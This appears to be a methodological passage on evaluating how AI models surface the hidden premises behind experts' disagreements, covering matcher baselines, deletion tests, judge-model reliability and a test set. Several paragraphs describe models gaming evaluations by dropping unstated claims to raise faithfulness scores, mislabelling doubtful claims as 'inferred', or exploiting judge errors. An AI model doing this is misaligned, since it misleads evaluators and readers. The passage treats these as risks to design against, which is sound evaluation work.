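Similarity measures are particularly weak at distinguishing opposites. "The right rate is below 2.33%" and "the right rate is above 2.33%" differ by one word, but a synthesis with the wrong one would give the opposite advice. ARCT could be used to test a matcher for this weakness, though its creators didn't intend that use. The two candidate premises in each ARCT item are similar in wording but support opposite conclusions, so a matcher that treats them as the same premise isn't fit for use.

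A lenient matcher also finds matches by accident. "The future is uncertain" could pass as a paraphrase of something in almost any reference. To measure this, one can score the model's list against the reference for a different pair of reports on the same subject. Suppose two of the eight premises match the wrong reference, which also has five. Precision is then 0.25, recall 0.40 and F1 about 0.31. The real F1 of 0.62 is better than that, but half of it is available without getting the dispute right. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1, the score is

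(0.615 − 0.308) / (1 − 0.308) ≈ 0.44

The different pair should be on the same subject. A list of premises about climate would hardly ever match a reference about painkillers, so the baseline would be misleadingly low.

### Deleting premises

The deletion test removes a premise that a source states explicitly and checks whether the model recovers it. The deleted sentence is the answer key, so nobody has to annotate anything.

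Pastor and Oostdijk's objection that deletion doesn't produce natural enthymemes also applies here, because writers mostly state claims that readers might find new or doubtful. When deleted, such claims can be harder to recover than natural omissions, because nothing else in the text may determine them, or easier, because the surrounding sentences may still refer to them. A good score shows that a model can restore a missing claim from context, but not that it would notice a claim the writer never thought of writing down.

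A model shouldn't always try to recover a missing premise. Suppose analyst A's full report gives the 1.4% rate and explains that people a century from now count as much as people today. If someone deletes only the rate, the model can recover it from A's figures. If someone also deletes the explanation, the model can't recover that, because other reasons could lead to the same rate. A model that names A's ethical view has made a lucky guess, and a test that rewards the guess encourages models to attribute views to experts who may not hold them. A sensible precaution is to have a few people try each item first. If they can't recover the premise either, the right answer is that the text leaves it open, perhaps with a short list of possibilities.

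An executive summary often leaves out a premise that the appendix states. Giving the model the summary and checking its output against the appendix tests it on an omission the author made, with a known answer. Two publications by the same person can also be used this way, such as an article that never mentions a discount rate and a letter in which the same economist gives one. This answers most of the objection, though summaries also leave things out to save space, and the author may have changed their mind between publications.

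The test also needs intact texts, because damaged texts alone can't show whether the model wrongly presents the rate as a hidden premise when the text states it.

### Substituting premises

When the substitution test uses a prose argument, the model that proposed the premise shouldn't judge what the altered argument supports. A person or a different model can read one version of the argument, without knowing whether it is the original, and report what follows from it.

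Some of the substitutions should be irrelevant, such as raising the project's cost from $10 billion to $10.2 billion. If readers reverse the conclusion for 60% of the proposed cruxes and 5% of the irrelevant changes, the model is finding premises that matter. If the figures are 15% and 10%, it is hardly better than choosing premises at random.

A premise can pass this test even though the source never relied on it. For example, a model that missed analyst C's misplaced decimal point would infer a 0.66% discount rate. Replacing that rate with B's 4% cuts the benefit to $2.0 billion and reverses the verdict on the project, so the rate looks like the crux of the disagreement even though C never used it. A tester therefore needs separate evidence from the text, an annotator or the author that the source relies on the premise.

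### Asking the author

A source's author is the best judge of whether a premise has been fairly attributed to them. Evaluators can ask the author whether they relied on each premise and whether their conclusion would change if it were false. Analyst A might say that they relied on the 1.4% rate, but that their conclusion wouldn't change if it were false, after seeing that 2% would lead to the same recommendation.

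People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding description of their own views, so the list of premises shown to each author should include decoys, such as a premise from somebody else's report and a trivial conditional. An author who accepts the decoys as readily as the model's premises is only agreeing out of politeness. Asking authors for their main assumptions before they see the list also helps.

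Authors aren't neutral, however, and Nordhaus and Zenghelis disagreed even about the source of their dispute. An author may also deny holding an awkward premise that the argument depends on. In that case, the synthesis should stop attributing the premise to the author, but it can still report that the argument fails without it.

### Whether readers decide better

The practical case for surfacing premises is that it helps people make decisions. ARCT, *ArgBench* and the critical-questions benchmark don't measure this, so good scores on them can't show that it does. The nearest evidence is a 2023 study by Musi and colleagues, which Calvo Figueras and Agerri cite as showing that critical questions help people recognize fallacious reasoning. But recognizing a fallacy doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision, and a question requires more work from the reader than a stated premise does.

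A direct trial wouldn't be hard to run. One group reads a smoothed paragraph about analysts A and B, and another reads the version that gives the 2.33% threshold. Half of each group learns that its finance ministry discounts at 2%, and the other half that it discounts at 3%. The right answer is to fund the project at 2% and reject it at 3%, so a group that always chose to fund it would be right only half the time. If 60% of the first group answered correctly, the trial would need about 150 readers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 75% in the second.

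A third group should read only the two original passages, since a synthesis isn't worth much if it helps readers less than two short paragraphs from the analysts. A fourth group could read a synthesis with an invented premise, marked as inferred, to test whether the label makes any readers doubt the premise. Without that group, a synthesis could score well in the trial by leading readers to the right decision, even if it misrepresented both experts.

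### When a faithfulness checker penalizes a correct inference

Many automatic evaluations split a text into claims and look for each one in the sources. They penalize a model for surfacing hidden premises, because by definition the sources don't state them.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou et al., 2026) evaluates stock research written by AI agents and counts a claim as a hallucination if it isn't in the source cited for it. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang et al., 2026) uses the category "synthesis hallucination" for content only weakly grounded in what the agent retrieved. Both definitions are reasonable for their purpose. Yu and colleagues are concerned about agents that lack evidence for part of a report and fill the gap from memory without saying so. But a surfaced premise such as "A's figure implies a discount rate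 of about 1.4%" isn't in A's passage either, so a checker that only looks for matching text will treat it the same way as a gap filled from memory.

Suppose a synthesis makes ten correct claims. Six are stated in the sources, three are the model's inferences, and one comes from outside the sources. A strict checker that accepts only stated claims gives the synthesis 60%. If the model deletes the other four claims, including the discount rates, the score rises to 100%. Using that score as a reward would train the model to leave out unstated premises that the reader needs.

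Dropping the check would be worse, because invented premises are the most serious risk in this task. A better solution is to use the provenance labels to give each kind of claim its own test.

| Label | What the checker decides | What it needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Whether the source makes this claim | The cited passage |
| Inferred | Whether the claim follows from the source's argument | The passage and the model's derivation |
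| Supplied | Whether the claim is true, and whether the synthesis keeps it separate from the source's views | An outside source |

A model could exploit this by labeling every doubtful claim "inferred". Requiring a derivation makes that harder, because a checker can repeat a calculation such as "100 / 24.9, then the hundredth root". The labels also need checking. Marking a stated premise as inferred is a small mistake, but the reverse is more serious because it tells the reader that the expert wrote something they didn't.

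The results should report the three scores separately. If a model gets 58 of 60 stated claims right, 18 of 30 inferred ones and 9 of 10 supplied ones, its overall accuracy is 85%, even though 40% of its inferred premises are wrong.

### How far to trust a judge model

There are too many of these checks for people to do, so a judge model will do most of them. How well judge models agree with people depends heavily on the question.

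| Judgment | Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two reconstructions is more faithful (Ryu and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.2% |
| Whether a question matches a reference (Calvo Figueras and Agerri) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Kappa 0.57 |
| Whether a question is useful, with no reference (Calvo Figueras and Agerri) | Three models | Kappa 0.1 at most |
| How good a stock report is (Haque and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 80.0% |
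| How good a stock report is (Haque and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% |
| How good a stock report is (Haque and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% |

The kappas and percentages aren't directly comparable, because only kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

The 89.2% agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one expert reviewing 120 pairs. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 82% to 94%. The expert was asked whether each of the judge's verdicts was correct, which probably produces more agreement than an independent choice would. Some of the pairs also included a reconstruction from AAR, the earlier engine that lost nearly four in five of its comparisons, so those pairs may have been easy to judge. And picking the better of two reconstructions doesn't show that the better one is good.

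The critical-questions results suggest that a reference helps the judge a great deal, because it then only has to recognize a paraphrase rather than decide by itself what would challenge the argument. The judges in those tests date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

Judges also have trouble noticing what is missing from an answer that reaches the right conclusion. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on decisions under written rules, such as whether to pay a claim. In its example, two answers correctly reject a claim. One relies on a missed deadline, although a valid waiver had excused the delay. The other mentions the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover it. Across six models, an average of 40.2% of correct answers had missing or inconsistent grounds.

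They then measured how often evaluators scored a correct answer with complete grounds above a correct answer with incomplete ones. Guessing would get 50%, and the best of 18 existing evaluators got 57.3%. A small reward model trained on this distinction got 69.2%. The benchmark covers grounds that an answer should state under given rules, which are easier to define than hidden premises. A judge of hidden premises therefore probably needs training or a reference too.

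*Deep FinResearch Bench* comes closest to scoring assumptions directly. One of its four quality measures is whether a report's assumptions are explicit, justified, specific and consistent with the rest of the analysis, and come with ranges or scenarios that show what happens if they are wrong. GPT-5 graded reports from four AI research agents and from professional analysts at one firm, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent).

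| Author | Quality of assumptions | Analytical depth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent | 1.45 | 2.60 |
| Grok's agent | 1.70 | 2.60 |
| Perplexity's agent | 1.90 | 2.40 |
| Professional analysts | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Gemini's agent | 2.00 | 3.00 |

The professional analysts scored far above the agents on depth but only "fair" on assumptions, where they did no better than the best agents. Expert reports of this kind leave many unstated assumptions for a synthesizer to recover, possibly because analysts write for investors who already share many of them. The agents are from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current agents would do.

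The measure covers a report's own assumptions, so an agent could score well on it without being able to recover anyone else's assumptions. GPT-5's 80.0% agreement comes from a check on eight companies and combines all four measures, so agreement on assumptions alone may be higher or lower. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in that check is a reason to compare any judge with people on the exact task before relying on it.

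That comparison has a second use, because it allows a correction for the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct premises and 20% of wrong ones, and accepts 62% of a model's premises overall. The true share of correct premises is

(0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.60

The same judge would score a model whose true share is 50% at 55%. A real difference of ten points between the two models shrinks to seven, so an unreliable judge can hide a real improvement as well as show a false one. The correction works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models. Training against the judge breaks that assumption, because the model learns to produce premises that the judge wrongly accepts.

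### A minimum test set

A test set with only real clashes of premises would favor a model that finds a crux everywhere. A useful minimum has five groups:

| Group | Example | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Different premises | Analysts A and B | Gives both implied rates and the 2.33% threshold |
| Different questions | A asks about the benefit to the world, B about the benefit to the country that pays | Answers each question separately |
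| Outdated fact | B uses a damage estimate of $30 billion that the agency has revised to $100 billion | Uses the new figure and mentions the revision |
| Error | C reports $52 billion instead of $5.2 billion | Corrects the figure and attributes no ethical view to C |
| No crux | A and B both recommend a project that costs $1 billion | Reports the agreement and doesn't invent a dispute |

The last group should also include pairs that agree on everything. The group should be large, because invented premises may be rare and still do a lot of damage. If a model invents no premises in 50 such pairs, its true rate of inventing them could still be as high as about 6%, or 26% if only 10 pairs were tested.

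Each pair should then appear in four versions that combine both source orders with both assignments of prestige, such as making A a Nobel laureate and B a graduate student, then swapping them. Yu and colleagues list over-reliance on early or prominent sources among the typical errors of research agents, and Tang and Lin found that calling a dissenter a specialist could make models abandon more of their correct answers. Neither order nor prestige changes the arithmetic, so the model should name the same crux and threshold in all four syntheses.

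The share of pairs that pass in all four versions is a better figure to report than the average score, which can hide failures. A model that passes 80% of the items in each version might pass the same 80% of pairs every time, or it might fail different pairs each time, so that only 20% pass in all four. Fifty pairs in each group make 250 pairs and 1,000 syntheses, few enough for people to check a good sample by hand.
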